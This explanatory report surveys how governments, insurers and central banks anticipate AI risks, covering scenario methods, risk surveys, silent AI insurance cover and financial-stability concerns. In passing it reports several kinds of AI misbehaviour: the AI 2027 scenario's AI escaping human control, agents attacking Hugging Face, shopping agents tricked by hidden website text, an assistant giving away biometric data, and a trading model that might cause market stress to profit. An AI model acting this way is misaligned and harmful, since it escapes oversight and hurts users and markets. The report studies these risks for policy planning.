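|---|---|---|---|
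| Respondents | 1,302 experts and leaders | Over 1,100 people in 136 countries | Over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies |
| What they judged | Severity of 33 global risks | Likelihood and severity of 28 global risks | The five biggest threats to their own country over two years |
| Misinformation | 2nd over two years, 4th over ten | 3rd | 5th in the G20 |
| AI | 30th over two years, 5th over ten | 17th | 4th in the US |

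The UN combined likelihood and severity into one score for importance, which avoids the main gap in the Forum's method. AI ranked 17th, but that rank is imprecise because less than one point separated 14th place from 19th, while scores overall ranged from 23.4 to 37.2. The UN also grouped AI with other frontier technologies, so the two surveys didn't rank quite the same thing.

The United Nations also asked how well international institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate each risk. Misinformation and AI both scored below average for preparedness. The UN then picked out 11 "global vulnerabilities", which were risks that respondents considered important and thought institutions were poorly prepared for. AI was one of them, despite ranking 17th for importance. This list is much more useful than a ranking by severity for a government deciding where to put extra effort, although many respondents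 probably knew little about what institutions were doing about biological risks, for example.

It is also useful to ask about timing. Asked when each risk would significantly harm a large part of humanity, 84 per cent of respondents said misinformation was already doing so. For AI, 42 per cent chose 2025 to 2031, the highest share for any risk in that period. This suggests that many respondents expected serious harm from AI between the time horizons of the Forum's two lists.

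Business leaders were more worried about the near future. Risk & Insurance's *Business Leaders Elevate Social and Technology Risks Alongside Economic Concerns* (2025) reports that misinformation entered the top five for G20 countries for the first time, and that US executives ranked AI fourth, just behind misinformation. Events affect this survey's rankings too. In 2020, the spread of infectious diseases rose 28 places to second in the Forum's survey of business leaders (Giger, *Global Risks*, 2020).

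AI ranked fourth among US executives and 30th in the Forum's main survey. Both rankings cover the next two years, so different time spans can't explain the gap. The executives may have more exposure to AI than the average respondent, or may be thinking more about competitors and job losses at home than about harm to the world. The method could also produce much of the difference. The executives each picked five risks instead of scoring them all, so a risk that a quarter of them pick can rank highly even if the rest ignore it. The Forum could test this by asking one group of people to score all the risks and also pick five.

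## Building scenarios and testing policy against them

The World Economic Forum scores each risk separately in its ranking, even though AI, unemployment and misinformation could make one another worse. Scenarios let planners test a policy against these risks together.

### From uncertainties to a handful of futures

The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* explains how the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built a set of scenarios in 2023. With help from more than 70 experts, the office listed 27 factors that would matter to the future of AI but were hard to predict, such as how independently systems could act and whether they could improve themselves. It grouped these into five "critical uncertainties" (capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics) and described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030.

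Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2^5, or 32, possible futures, which is far too many to write or use. Planners therefore rule out futures containing outcomes that can't occur together, a technique called morphological analysis. They compare the uncertainties two at a time, which gives ten pairs with four combinations of outcomes each, or 40 combinations to judge. The first combination they reject removes eight futures, because the other three uncertainties could each go either way.

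GO-Science narrowed the possibilities to 13 futures this way, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Either step can eliminate an important future. For example, planners might reject a future in which few people use very capable AI, even though legal barriers or restricted access could produce it, as GO-Science's updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), acknowledges.

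Finally, writers turn each surviving combination into a story of how it came about. GO-Science leaves new UK policies out of its stories so that departments can add their own and explore the effects.

### A policy that fails in one future

Suppose our consumer agency wants the companies that supply shopping agents to refund customers whenever a website tricks an agent into overpaying. The plan might fail if such tricks become common, or if people start running their own agents on open-weight models instead of using a company's. The figures below are invented.

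| Future | Yearly losses from tricks | Share refunded | Losses left with customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies supply agents, tricks are rare | £2m | 95% | £0.1m |
| A few companies supply agents, tricks are common | £200m | 95% | £10m |
| People run their own agents, tricks are rare | £2m | 20% | £1.6m |
| People run their own agents, tricks are common | £200m | 20% | £160m |

The rule fails only in the last scenario, where people run agents at home and tricks are common. Someone who runs an agent at home has no supplier to claim from, but this hardly matters while tricks are rare. An agency that considered only one of these two uncertainties could easily miss the problem.

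It could then add a second rule requiring banks to hold large purchases by agents for an hour so customers can cancel them. Or it could wait to add this rule until it sees a warning sign, such as agents run at home making a tenth of all purchases.

GO-Science calls this stress testing and recommends two other exercises. In backcasting, a team describes the 2030 it wants and works backwards to the steps needed to get there. A team can also add a shock to a scenario, such as the discovery that safety checks everyone relied on don't work.

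### Tracing the knock-on effects

A futures wheel helps a team find the indirect consequences of a development. Someone writes the development in the middle of a sheet of paper, and the group asks what would happen next. The answers form the first ring. The group then asks the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds in all. If every question produced three answers, the rings would contain 3, 9 and 27 consequences.

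In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), teams assumed that an AI product had become mainstream and listed its effects without judging them. They then marked each effect as good, bad or neutral. For each bad effect, they looked for a remedy that a company, an official or a user could realistically carry out.

A wheel for shopping agents might run from agents doing most of the shopping, to shops redesigning their websites for agents, to small shops losing sales because they can't afford the work, to empty high streets. Each step sounds reasonable, but if each of the three consequences has a 70 per cent chance of following from the step before, the whole chain has only a 34 per cent chance (0.7^3). A wheel doesn't show this drop in probability, so consequences in the outer ring can look as likely as those in the inner one.

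Cross-impact analysis estimates how developments change one another's chances. Suppose experts see a 40 per cent chance that most people will run their own agents, and a 30 per cent chance that tricks will become common. If the two were unrelated, the probability of both would be 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent. But agents that people run themselves may have weaker defences, so the experts think tricks would have a 60 per cent chance of becoming common in that case. The probability of both, and so of the future in which the refund rule fails, is then 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 per cent, which is twice the first estimate.

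The method also exposes inconsistent answers. If the overall chance of common tricks is 30 per cent, the chance of them when most people don't run their own agents has to be (0.30 − 0.24) / 0.6, or 10 per cent. An expert who says 25 per cent must change one of the figures.

The main drawback is the number of questions. Ten developments need 90 conditional estimates, and few experts will think carefully about all of them. GO-Science uses a simpler version that records only the direction of each influence. Wider access to models makes misuse harder to control, for example, while weak international cooperation tends to weaken security. Some influences run both ways, since very poor security could also frighten governments into cooperating.

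The OECD method for emerging critical risks applies both techniques to the results of a scan. Experts then place the risks in several "Risk-Worlds", scenarios that show how a risk might appear under different conditions. The method focuses on the source of a risk, including the vulnerabilities that let it do harm and how a country could manage it.

In a scan, the consumer agency might find the experiment with hidden text on a shop's page, and in the later steps it might learn that the danger depends on who runs the agents. It should then add the share of agents run at home to its watch list, so that the next scan covers it.

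### What AI agents found and people added

In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had AI agents fill in futures wheels for four products: a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app that matches people seeking assisted death with providers. Each wheel used six agents with different attitudes, from alarmed to enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90 per cent of the final consequences were negative.

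The researchers ran the process 30 times for each product. The average number of consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot. The software then removed benefits and duplicates, which left 27 to 47 distinct systemic risks, meaning risks that could spread widely through society.

The researchers also asked 42 experts and 42 members of the public to fill in wheels, each working alone. Without AI help, the experts came up with only 7 to 17 distinct risks per product and the public with 14 to 20. Other experts rated the risks people came up with as less original than the agents' but more likely and more severe.

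Seven senior specialists reviewed the agents' lists for the three less mature products and added 19 risks. One asked whether anyone would find out if a child told the toy about abuse. Others raised electronic waste from discarded toys and a grey market in drugs for assisted dying. Members of the public tended to describe direct harm to individuals, such as someone using the app against an unwilling person. The agents used more bureaucratic phrases, such as "regulatory fragmentation".

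Raters judged 93 per cent of the agents' risks to be systemic, but this partly reflects the agents' instructions, which asked for systemic consequences and defined them. The seven specialists were stricter, accepting about 75 per cent. They rejected some risks, such as data breaches, because they could apply to any AI product. Nobody knows which risks will occur, and different panels rated the agents' risks and those that people proposed.

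The study is good evidence that agents can produce a long list cheaply, even with a small model that is now old. It also suggests that people who know children, grief or medicine will spot important things the list lacks. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) tested a way to combine agents' lists with people's knowledge. Teams that started from risks generated by simulated agents found more second- and third-order risks than teams that started from practitioners' risks. The additional risks aren't necessarily better, however, and someone still has to screen them.

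### The British, Canadian and OECD futures

GO-Science published its update with the AI Security Institute and the UK's technology department in June 2026. It now treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, and scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
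| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

None of the five futures has very capable AI that people can control, which is an important gap. Take-Off is the only one with a capability score above 3, and it also has the lowest security score. A department whose policy fails in Take-Off therefore can't tell whether it failed because AI was so capable or because people had lost control of it. The most similar scenario in the 2023 set scored 4 for safety, and GO-Science lowered this to 1. Departments could fill the gap by adding a sixth future of this kind.

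The lowest capability level in the scenarios may already be too low. In the two scenarios with a capability score of 1, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days. METR estimated in November 2026 that public models could already complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, with a success rate of about 50%.

Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI*, from February 2026, takes a very different approach. Its four scenarios are called "AI everywhere all at once", "Wired for connection", "Algorithms in the shadows", and "Automation's ripples and riptides". The first three assume that AI is everywhere but differ in which part of life it changes. They use comics, short stories and invented documents, some dated 2035. In one comic, a father asks his AI assistant to find a pizza coupon, and it hands over his biometric data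 to get it.

That comic would help our consumer agency more than anything in the British set, because it shows a specific harm that a rule could prevent. GO-Science acknowledges that its six uncertainties don't focus on effects on society. But the Canadian scenarios are much less useful than the British ones for testing a budget or a jobs programme against slower AI progress. Policy Horizons says they offer no specific policy guidance, and no public record links them to a decision. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a separate Canadian workshop that was closer to senior decision-makers, because the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted it.

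The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* presents four scenarios that differ mainly in the pace of AI progress. This makes them easy to compare and reuse, and the *International AI Safety Report* has reused them, but a ministry has to work out the effects on jobs or security itself. CFG, a European think tank, places its five scenarios along two axes: the pace of AI progress and how concentrated AI development is.

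### How the UK's 2023 scenarios have held up

The 2023 scenarios described 2030, so events to the end of 2026 can only show the direction of change. The descriptions below come from GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024).

| 2023 scenario | What it described | Fit by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow progress and disappointed investors | Poor on both |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, with tools made for misuse | Good on misuse, but models are far more capable |
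| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Narrow systems replace workers, and the public objects | Models are general, and the effect on jobs is unclear |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Very general systems spread quickly and become too hard to test fully | The closest on capability and testing |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source models cause harm through misuse and accidents | Good on misuse, but a notable accident involved closed models |

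The autumn 2026 cyberattacks, in which criminals combined free attack tools with cheap Chinese models, resemble the "Wild West" scenario. In the accident in the last row, unreleased OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. A department that expected accidents to come mainly from open-source models would have been monitoring the wrong models.

The five scenarios differ so much that at least one was bound to look partly right, so the changes GO-Science expected in most futures are a better test. It said frontier models would keep improving, a few companies would stay at or near the front, AI would worsen existing harms, and more services would use machine learning. These were fairly safe predictions in 2023, and all four have broadly held up, though AI's effect on elections was smaller than many feared.

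GO-Science was less successful at anticipating how these things would happen. It attributed progress mainly to more computing power and training data, whereas its 2026 update attributes more of it to later stages of training and to models that reason before answering. It named Falcon and Mistral as examples of open-source models, but Chinese developers have since taken the lead in open-weight models. In its lowest outcome for capability, AI was limited to "call and response" under human supervision, and agents passed that point years before the date the scenarios describe.

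GO-Science concluded in 2026 that its original uncertainties still covered the main issues. That is true of the topics, but the possible outcomes needed replacing in under three years. Putting dates on claims makes such changes easier to notice. In one of CFG's scenarios, a shortage of data limits progress by 2026, so a team can now see that the scenario no longer fits events.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

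GO-Science leaves likelihoods out, arguing that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that planners should prepare for futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding instead of debating exact odds. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. The review isn't systematic, and language models drafted most of it for the researchers to check, but neither limitation affects this argument.

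Forecasts of advanced AI are also unstable. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a single year. Rewording the question could shift answers by 10 to 15 years. People with similar training who look at the same data still disagree.

The argument for giving scenarios probabilities is that nobody can prepare for everything. If a report gives none, readers will supply their own, perhaps by treating five scenarios as equally likely. A rough probability is often enough to decide on a policy. Suppose the consumer agency's one-hour delay costs £5 million a year and would prevent £128 million of the £160 million in losses in the worst scenario. If we ignore smaller savings in the other scenarios, the delay is worthwhile when the worst one has a probability above 5/128, or about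 4 per cent. An expert who said 12 per cent and another who said 24 would both support it. If the delay cost £20 million, the threshold would be about 16 per cent, and only the second expert would support it.

Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts, because a minister who knows that an event has a 20 per cent chance still doesn't know whether a policy would change that chance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, comes close to providing these. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Assuming practical safeguards, they put only five above 10 per cent.

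The drop from 18 to five is useful because it estimates what safeguards could achieve. The probabilities themselves are harder to believe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 per cent. The risks overlap, which would lower that figure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also counts a financial loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, a much lower threshold than a million deaths.

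Planners should forecast the few conditions that would make a policy fail, rather than give a probability to a whole story like Take-Off, which becomes less likely with every added detail. They can also agree on triggers for revising a plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, plans that assume slow progress should be reconsidered. On METR's November trend, it would take less than six months for models to reach an even chance of completing an 80-hour task, so that review may be due soon.

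### When a story passes for a forecast

Adding details to a scenario makes it less likely but easier to believe. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the chance that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them.

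*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could automate its own development and escape human control. US vice-president JD Vance said the next month that he had read it. Its vivid story reached powerful people whom a table of probabilities might not have reached. However, Kokotajlo's median estimate had already moved to 2028 by the time it was published, and many readers will remember the year in the title better than the uncertainty around it.

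Official scenarios can also be hard to tell apart from predictions. GO-Science says its findings are not predictions, but one finding is that the frontier AI market "is expected to remain highly concentrated", even though many companies compete at the frontier in its own Open Frontier scenario. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) then reported the finding as something "the government expects", although GO-Science had said the document was not a statement of policy.

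There is some evidence that scenarios change judgements. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published field experiments in 2015 in which experts assessed long-term investments before and after using scenarios. Experts judged an investment more favourably after a scenario in which it proved useful, and less favourably after one in which it didn't. After several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments. This is a good reason to show a minister a set of scenarios rather than only one.

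Evidence from government is much weaker. GO-Science says departments have used its 2023 scenarios widely, but this is its own account. Its most detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted three of the 2026 scenarios and checked them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and people in the AI industry. The case study doesn't name a decision that changed as a result. The department also assumed advanced AI and left out both scenarios in which progress slows, so it couldn't test how a hospital plan that relied on AI would fare if the technology fell short.

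Departments could collect better evidence cheaply. Each policy team would write down which option it preferred and why, before and after a scenario workshop. Other teams would spend the same time on an ordinary briefing about AI. If the scenario teams changed their plans no more often than the others, the department could save the cost of writing the scenarios.

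## Scanning for insured losses

Policy teams use scenarios to test plans they can still change. Insurers also have to check contracts they have already signed, which may cover hazards without mentioning them. Suppose an accountant uses a chatbot to prepare a client's tax return and the chatbot makes a mistake. If the accountant's professional indemnity policy, which covers bad advice, doesn't mention AI, the insurer could have to pay even though it didn't consider chatbots when setting the premium.

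Silent AI cover is AI risk that a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes (Wilhelm, *Silent AI cover*, 2025). Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. In 2017 the malware NotPetya disabled thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, lost in two courts, and settled in 2024. In July 2019, two years after NotPetya, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many separate insurers sell cover, issued a bulletin on cyber risk. It required every policy either to grant cyber cover expressly or to exclude it (Regulation Tomorrow, *Silent AI risks finally make some noise*, 2026).

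### From first signal to underwriter

Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), traces its scanning programme to a question its chief risk officer asked in 2000: "What will be the next asbestos?" (Swiss Re, 2019). Insurers had covered asbestos companies for decades before most of the claims arrived, and the losses have passed $100 billion. Swiss Re concluded that many of the industry's defining losses came from developments insurers had missed, not from pricing errors.

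Swiss Re's programme is called SONAR, short for "systematic observation of notions associated with risk". Underwriters, client managers and risk experts submit signals through an internal platform, according to the programme's web page, *SONAR*. Specialists then group the signals, add others from outside researchers and scanning software, and investigate a few in depth, as the company's *Emerging risks* describes. Swiss Re acknowledges in *Our SONAR framework* that many signals never become emerging risks.

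The specialists rate each theme by its impact, when it could cause losses, and which lines of business it affects. The detailed entries in Swiss Re's *SONAR 2025* (2025) score the impact on six business areas from 0 to 4. These separate scores are more useful to an insurer than one overall rank because they show which underwriters need to act.

Swiss Re's best-documented example is antibiotic resistance. An employee's signal entered SONAR in 2010 and appeared in an internal report in 2011. Analysts later added resistance to the company's influenza model, including a scenario in which antibiotics stop working completely. A risk update for the life and health business covered the subject in August 2016, six years after the first signal. That pace may suit a slow biological change, but it would be far too slow for AI. Swiss Re's slides wrongly say that the World Health Organization first looked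 at resistance in 2014; it published a global strategy on the subject in 2001.

Lloyd's works differently because it oversees a market. It sets disaster scenarios, and each syndicate (a group that takes on risks there) must estimate how much it would lose in each. It can also change policies across the market with a single bulletin, as it did for cyber. Munich Re, another large reinsurer, relies on in-house specialists much as Swiss Re does.

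Insurers also share their lists. The Geneva Association (2015) described the CRO Forum as a group of chief risk officers from 25 insurers and reinsurers, mostly European. Swiss Re's first public *SONAR* report, from 2013, drew on the Forum's "risk radar". Swiss Re is a member of the Forum, so a hazard that appears on both lists may not have had two independent assessments.

### AI in successive SONAR reports

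AI has appeared in most of the public editions, but the theme keeps changing.

| Edition | Theme involving AI |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Robots among people |
| 2017 | Who is liable when a robot causes harm |
| 2018 | Opaque and biased algorithms |
| 2019 | AI in healthcare |
| 2020 | Deepfakes |
| 2021 | Whether people are ready to deal with bots |
| 2023 | Attackers hacking AI systems |
| 2024 | Silent AI cover |
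| 2025 | Insurance fraud with deepfakes, and skills shortages as AI changes jobs |

Most of these themes concern harm that AI might do. The 2024 theme, which came more than a year after ChatGPT brought chatbots into ordinary offices, also addressed which losses insurers had already agreed to cover. Swiss Re rated the 2023 and 2024 themes as high impact.

The time ratings are hard to score. Atlas Magazine's *Swiss Re publishes a new list of emerging risks* reports that the 2017 edition rated AI legislation as a moderate-impact risk more than three years away. The EU's AI Act came into force seven years later, so the rating was right, but it was unlikely to be wrong because "more than three years" has no upper limit.

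Deepfakes, which Swiss Re included as a theme in 2020, are a better test of its scanning. More than three years later, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong lost £20 million of the company's money to criminals on a faked video call. But in March 2019 criminals had already used an imitation of an executive's voice to steal about €220,000 from a British energy company, and the victim's insurer had described the case publicly. Swiss Re had therefore picked up a type of loss that already existed on a small scale and later grew, which is still useful to an underwriter.

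A theme returns only when Swiss Re sees significant new developments, so its absence from an edition doesn't mean the company has stopped worrying about it.

### What businesses fear and what they claim for

Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026) surveyed 3,338 risk management experts in 97 countries and territories about the main concerns for the year ahead. AI appeared in 32 per cent of responses and ranked second, behind cyber incidents. It rose from tenth a year earlier, which Allianz's *Identifying the major business risks for 2026* (2026) calls the biggest jump in the ranking. Bean and Hall's *19th Annual Survey of Emerging Risks* (2026) found that actuaries also put AI among their leading concerns.

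These surveys measure worry, while claims data record what policyholders have asked insurers to pay for. LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a press release from November, states that on current claims data, AI would not rank among commercial insurers' top 20 causes of loss. The likely reasons are that most of the losses have not happened yet or that insurers have recorded them under other headings. Allianz now sorts AI losses into four types, and the last column below shows where an insurer would probably record each example.

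| Type | Example | Likely heading |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: AI causes the harm | A driver-assistance system allegedly misses a vehicle in a truck's blind spot | Product liability |
| Related: AI is a factor in a wider failure | Shareholders sue executives for exaggerating their company's use of AI ("AI washing") | Directors' and officers' liability |
| Accelerated: AI helps a criminal | The faked video call at Arup | Crime or cyber |
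| Dependency: reliance on AI makes a loss worse | A retailer's AI-run warehouses switch to paper during an outage | Cyber or business interruption |

*AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes a retailer hit by an outage that AI didn't cause. Staff working on paper during the outage picked the wrong products and lost track of stock. Allianz thinks the retailer's dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did. An analyst searching the claims files for "AI" could easily miss this loss.

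The press release says that cases like the truck crash and the AI-washing suits could cost the industry about $100 million in total, while Hinton reports that figure for each case. Even at about $100 million per case, the losses would be tiny compared with those from asbestos.

Court filings may be a better early warning sign because lawsuits usually come well before settlements. Investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in the US in 2023, 16 in 2025, and 22 in the first eight months of 2026, a pace of 33 a year. However, many of these suits concern what executives said about AI, so they are weak evidence of how often AI itself fails.

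### Why one shared model changes the sums

To see how accumulation (many losses from one cause) affects an insurer, suppose it sells 10,000 policies and each customer has a 1 per cent chance each year of an AI failure that costs £1 million. The insurer's expected losses are 10,000 × 0.01 × £1 million, or £100 million a year.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs the insurer £1 million. Expected losses are £100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × £1 million, or about £10 million. Losses fall between £90 million and £110 million in most years, and the insurer can plan for them. If every customer uses the same model and they all fail together or not at all, expected losses are still £100 million, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1%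 chance of paying £10 billion. The standard deviation is then £10 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about £1 billion.

Real customers fall somewhere in between. If *r* is the correlation between any two customers' failures, the standard deviation is

£10 million × √(1 + 9,999*r*).

A correlation of only 0.01 raises it tenfold, to £100 million. The same correlation raises the chance that two particular customers both fail in the same year from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a change too small for any insurer to detect from a few years of claims.

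A record with few claims is weak evidence of low risk when many policyholders rely on the same AI model. If that model has a 1 per cent chance of causing claims each year, the chance of five years without any is 0.99^5, or about 95 per cent. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that reliance on a few model providers makes it more likely that one failure will cause many claims at once. Banks face a similar problem with shared suppliers.

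Accumulation also raises the price. Suppose investors want 8 per cent a year on the money an insurer holds for bad years. If failures are independent, £30 million on top of expected losses covers nearly every year and adds £240 to each policy's £10,000 of expected claims. If customers share one model, the insurer needs £9.9 billion on top of expected losses, which adds £79,200 to each policy. Few customers would pay £89,200 to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing £1 million, so the insurer is likely to cap the cover or exclude the risk.

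### What insurers changed in 2025 and 2026

Musselwhite (2025), of the law firm DAC Beachcroft, reported that by November 2025 the risk of silent AI was prompting insurers to rewrite policies, limit riskier business and review their own reinsurance. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Another law firm, Fenwick, finds that exclusions are more common than explicit cover.

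Some exclusions are very broad. The US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. The effect of such wordings depends heavily on how they define AI, which was on the agenda of *AI and Policy Wordings*, a talk to the trade body for Lloyd's insurers (Hopkins, 2026). Email filters and accounting software already use AI, so a broad definition could let an insurer refuse an ordinary claim because an AI tool played a small part in it.

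Other insurers sell affirmative cover, which names AI explicitly. LION Specialty's *The single most consequential coverage issue facing financial institution boards in 2026* counts roughly six to ten products launched within 12 to 18 months. Armilla's covers invented answers, models whose performance declines, and mistakes by AI agents. Testudo's covers lawsuits over generative AI, and Munich Re's aiSure guarantees a model's performance. Yet in June 2026 an underwriting director told a conference that affirmative cover was still hard to find, and that common clauses in cyber policies could still provide AI cover unintentionally, known as silent cover (Insurance Times, 2026).

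Swiss Re's *AI* recommends inventing loss scenarios and checking how each existing policy would apply. An insurer could try this with the shopping agents that worry our consumer agency. Suppose hidden text on a website makes one supplier's agent overpay on behalf of 50,000 customers. The supplier might claim on its cyber policy because someone attacked the agent, or on its professional indemnity policy because the service was faulty. If the supplier's share price fell, investors might sue its directors, who have their own policy. The same insurer could have sold all three policies. Lloyd's underwriters expect professional indemnity to be the type of insurance most affected by an AI loss event, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Professional indemnity faces biggest impact from AI loss event, say underwriters* (2026).

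Scanning probably contributed to these changes. Swiss Re urged insurers to start discussing silent AI in 2024, and many of the new wordings followed within two years. But lawsuits were also increasing over that period, and insurers remembered silent cyber, so some of the changes would have happened anyway.

### Do prices give an early warning?

In a press release, the Swiss Re Institute (2026) credits insurance with "giving the risk a price". That price might also serve as a warning to others, because insurers lose their own money when they underestimate a hazard. If premiums doubled for companies that use AI agents, for example, a regulator would have reason to find out why.

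Insurance prices have been a poor guide to AI risk so far, partly because insurers have few confirmed AI claims to base them on. Competition also affects prices. If expected claims rise from £6,000 to £8,000 a policy while competition cuts the insurer's margin by £2,000, the premium stays the same and outsiders don't see the increase in risk. Something like this may be happening now. Swiss Re Institute's *USD 750 billion AI investment boom and geopolitical fragmentation reshape insurance landscape* forecasts that real premium growth outside life insurance will slow to 0.6 per cent in 2026, partly because of competitive pricing. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* reports that AI exposure is building up in liability insurance.

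Cyber insurance premiums gave no obvious warning either. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026) reported on 2 September that worldwide premiums were on track for $16.4 billion, after growing by a steady 5 per cent a year since 2022. AI-assisted attacks were starting to rise at about that time. Total premiums depend on both price and the number of customers, so steady growth doesn't rule out a price rise.

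Insurers also have a commercial interest in how people see the risk. In 2024 Swiss Re called AI cover "a significant opportunity for the industry", though it also warned that AI risks could "accumulate unseen" in insurers' portfolios (both quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *Swiss Re ranks current future AI threats to industry* (2024)). Allianz describes confirmed losses as "the tip of the iceberg". It may be right, but it sells both insurance and advice on managing risk. It could test the claim by rereading 500 randomly chosen files from its recent cyber, crime and liability claims and counting how many involved AI.

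Insurers tend to exclude a risk before measuring it, which is the biggest problem for anyone who wants to learn from prices. Once they exclude a hazard, they collect no premiums for it, pay no claims and gather no data. Swiss Re acknowledges that acting too early leaves clients without protection, while acting too late increases its own potential losses. An exclusion also doesn't mean insurers think harm is likely. In the example above, the chance of failure was 1 per cent whether the policy cost £10,240 or £89,200.

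Exclusions are still worth scanning because they have dates, name a hazard and lose the insurer some business. A regulator could log each new exclusion and ask whoever drafted it what loss they had in mind. To track prices, it could ask ten insurers every six months to quote for the same invented company, listing expected claims separately from the cost of capital and the profit margin. A rise in expected claims across most of the ten would be a much better warning than a rise in premiums.

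## Watching for AI risks to financial stability

An insurer can protect itself from a shared AI failure by excluding it from coverage, but the loss then stays with its customers, some of which are banks. The central banks and regulators responsible for financial stability have to consider where such losses end up. They try to keep payments, lending and markets working through a shock, so they worry less about one firm's loss than about faults that spread between firms.

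The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which sets out its Financial Policy Committee's view of AI, explains that firms can each manage their own risks well and still make a shock worse together. Suppose 20 funds each use a pricing model to decide when to sell £100 million of government bonds, and every £100 million sold lowers the price by 0.1 per cent. If the funds use different models and sell on different days, the price hardly moves on any one day. If they all use the same model, they sell £2 billion at once and the price falls by 2 per cent. A hedge fund that bought the bonds with £19 of borrowed money for every £1 of its own then loses 40 per cent of its capital and may have to sell too.

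### How a fault could spread

Funds could trade alike because they use the same models or data, or because they independently develop similar models. When the IMF asked market participants in 2024 about generative AI in capital markets, the risks they cited most were this kind of herding and market concentration. The Bank of England also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause it.

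In April 2025 the Bank of England did not think autonomous trading models were in widespread use. A year later, it said in its reply to a parliamentary inquiry that it expected the risks from advanced AI to increase, "potentially rapidly". By November its committee was examining how AI agents at different firms might respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

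There is still little evidence of harm. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, found little sign that AI had made markets move together. It cited a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings. That suggests investors already rely on one service, but not that it makes them all buy or sell the same things. AI could even reduce herding if it helps fund managers tailor portfolios to each client.

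Shared suppliers create a simpler danger. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike interrupted banking and payment services in many countries. If banks came to rely on the same AI model to serve customers, an outage could similarly stop urgent payments.

A shared error would be harder to notice. If many lenders build on the same open-source component, and it underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants, they will all lend restaurants too much and discover the losses at the same time. The Bank compares this with the mispriced debt behind the 2008 crisis. About half the firms in its 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used, so they might not find such an error.

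Cyberattacks could also spread through a weakness that many firms share, although AI helps defenders find weaknesses too. Fraud is less of a threat to the whole system while the losses are small and scattered. It becomes a systemic threat if people stop trusting their banks, for example if fake news of a collapse starts a run. Runs can be large and fast even when no deepfake starts them. In March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day.

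### The financing of the AI boom

AI can hurt even a bank that doesn't use it, because investors and lenders have put so much money into the companies that build it. In December 2025 the Bank of England judged that many asset prices were stretched, particularly those of AI companies (Commons (2025), in *DM BRIEF*). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) also noted a substantial rise in borrowing to buy shares.

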